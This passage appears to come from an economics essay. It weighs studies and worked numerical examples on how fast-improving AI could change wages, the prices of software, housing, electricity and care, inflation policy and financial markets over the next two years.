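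Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, average effects on both were close to zero, and they could rule out changes of more than a few percent. Their averages could hide a fall in hiring of young people, and Danish firms may differ from American ones, so both studies could be right.

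Hanson also argues that if AI makes programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But whether total pay should rise depends on how much more software customers want when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price halves. If the elasticity of demand is 2, customers buy four times as much and spend twice as much. If it is 0.5, they buy about 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. In the app stores where the number of new programs multiplied, use did not, which suggests that demand may be closer to the second case. A reader of his blog adds that most companies had not yet been through a yearly pay review since AI agents became clearly useful.

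### When wages rise and when they collapse

None of these studies covers an AI that can do nearly all office work. Favaro and Clark admit that it is hard to predict the economy "if human labor stops being competitive", but they expect no immediate change in how markets function.

The effect on wages depends on whether people remain a bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is 0.5, for example, unlimited AI only doubles output, but workers' share of income rises from half to all of it, so the average wage quadruples. Electricians would see a similar effect if AI designed a thousand data centres that only they could wire.

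If AI can do a job, the cost of AI sets a ceiling on the wage. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and AI can do an hour's worth of her work for $4. Her clients have no reason to pay her more than $4 for that work, unless they value having a person do it. Wages can also fall in jobs that AI can't do. If she and thousands of others retrain as carers, for example, carers' pay may fall.

Scarce chips could protect wages for a while. To take invented numbers again, suppose one hour on an AI server replaces ten hours of human translation, and a drug company will pay $400 for that server hour. The owner won't rent the server to a translation firm for less, so AI translation costs at least $40 per hour of human work replaced. A translator can therefore charge up to $40 an hour and still compete, even though the AI is ten times as fast. If new chip factories bring the price of a server hour down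 to $40, the most she can charge falls to $4.

In the first two years after full recursive self-improvement, chips would probably still be scarce, which makes an immediate collapse of all wages unlikely. But better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If AI learned to do the same translation with a tenth of the computing power, the ceiling on the translator's pay would fall from $40 to $4, even if no new chip factories were built. This is the most direct way self-improvement could hurt workers quickly.

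The Citrini essay predicted that lost wages would also destroy demand, leaving an economy that produces more and more for customers who can't pay. Halperin isn't convinced, because the revenue from everything sold becomes somebody's income. If workers don't get it, owners do, and they will spend or invest it. He is right about the total, but orders for data centres elsewhere won't save a supermarket in a town of laid-off accountants. Owners may also spend their gains more slowly than workers lose their wages.

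### What gets cheap, and what doesn't

Software, translation, tutoring and routine legal advice could become very cheap to produce within months, because labour is most of their cost and AI companies can deliver them over the internet. But their prices would fall towards the cost of computing only if several companies competed. If a lawyer charges $300 for a contract and only one company has an AI good enough to write it, that company can charge $250. Recursive self-improvement could weaken competition by putting one company far ahead, so customers might have to wait for low prices even after costs have fallen.

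AI would lower the price of houses less, because they need land, materials and builders. Suppose a new house costs $400,000, and 10 percent of that is design, paperwork and sales fees. If AI did that work for free, the house would still cost $360,000. If expectations of faster growth also raised mortgage rates from 6 to 8 percent, the monthly payment on a 30-year loan covering the whole price would rise from about $2,400 to $2,640, even though the house was cheaper.

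| Product | What AI could replace at once | What stays scarce | Likely price within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and routine advice | Most of the work | Computing power, trust, someone to pay for mistakes | Much lower if companies compete |
| Housing | Design and paperwork | Land, materials, builders | Little change, or higher |
| Electricity | Planning and forecasting | Power stations and grid connections | Higher near large data centres |
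| Care for old people | Records and scheduling | People who can lift, wash and comfort | Depends on carers' wages |

AI could raise or lower carers' pay. If it makes people richer, they will want more care and bid up pay. If office workers lose their jobs and look for work in care homes, pay could fall. Nursing would adjust more slowly than less skilled care, since nurses need years of training.

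Housing alone makes up about a third of the official US consumer basket. If a tenth of a family's spending went on things that AI made 90 percent cheaper, its cost of living would fall by 9 percent, which would be a large gain for one year but would not bring abundance.

Central banks may also stop the average price from falling. Most aim for inflation of about 2 percent. Suppose AI makes a tenth of what consumers spend money on 30 percent cheaper in a year. To reach 2 percent inflation overall, other prices would have to rise by about 5.6 percent. In *Less Than Zero*, the economist George Selgin argued that central banks should instead let prices fall when productivity grows, so that people whose wages stay the same can buy more. A central bank could adopt this policy in one meeting, but people with large debts would be worse off.

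### How much of the claim about markets survives

Trading could change within months, because it needs no robots and algorithms already place a large share of the orders on American stock exchanges. If most funds used copies of the same few models, they might all try to sell at once. On 6 May 2010, much simpler programs helped push the Dow Jones index down about 9 percent before it recovered most of the loss, all within an hour. Exchanges have since introduced automatic pauses to give people time to think, but these would help less if nobody at a fund understood why its AI was selling.

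Ending wages as the main source of income would be a much larger change. Wages and benefits make up roughly 60 percent of American national income. If national income did not grow, their share would fall to half only if employers stopped paying a sixth of today's wages and kept the money. At average pay, that is about 27 million jobs. Jobs can disappear quickly. Unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in two months in 2020 because governments closed businesses and frightened customers stayed away. But to replace 27 million people for good, firms would need AI that can do their work, enough chips to run it and time to reorganise.

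Clark himself expects AI to improve very fast but spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). He is probably right about wages, housing, energy and care for the first two years. His view is much less convincing for financial markets and services that people buy online, where self-improving AI could change both prices and how the market works within those two years. Favaro and Clark's sentence is too broad because it treats all of these alike.
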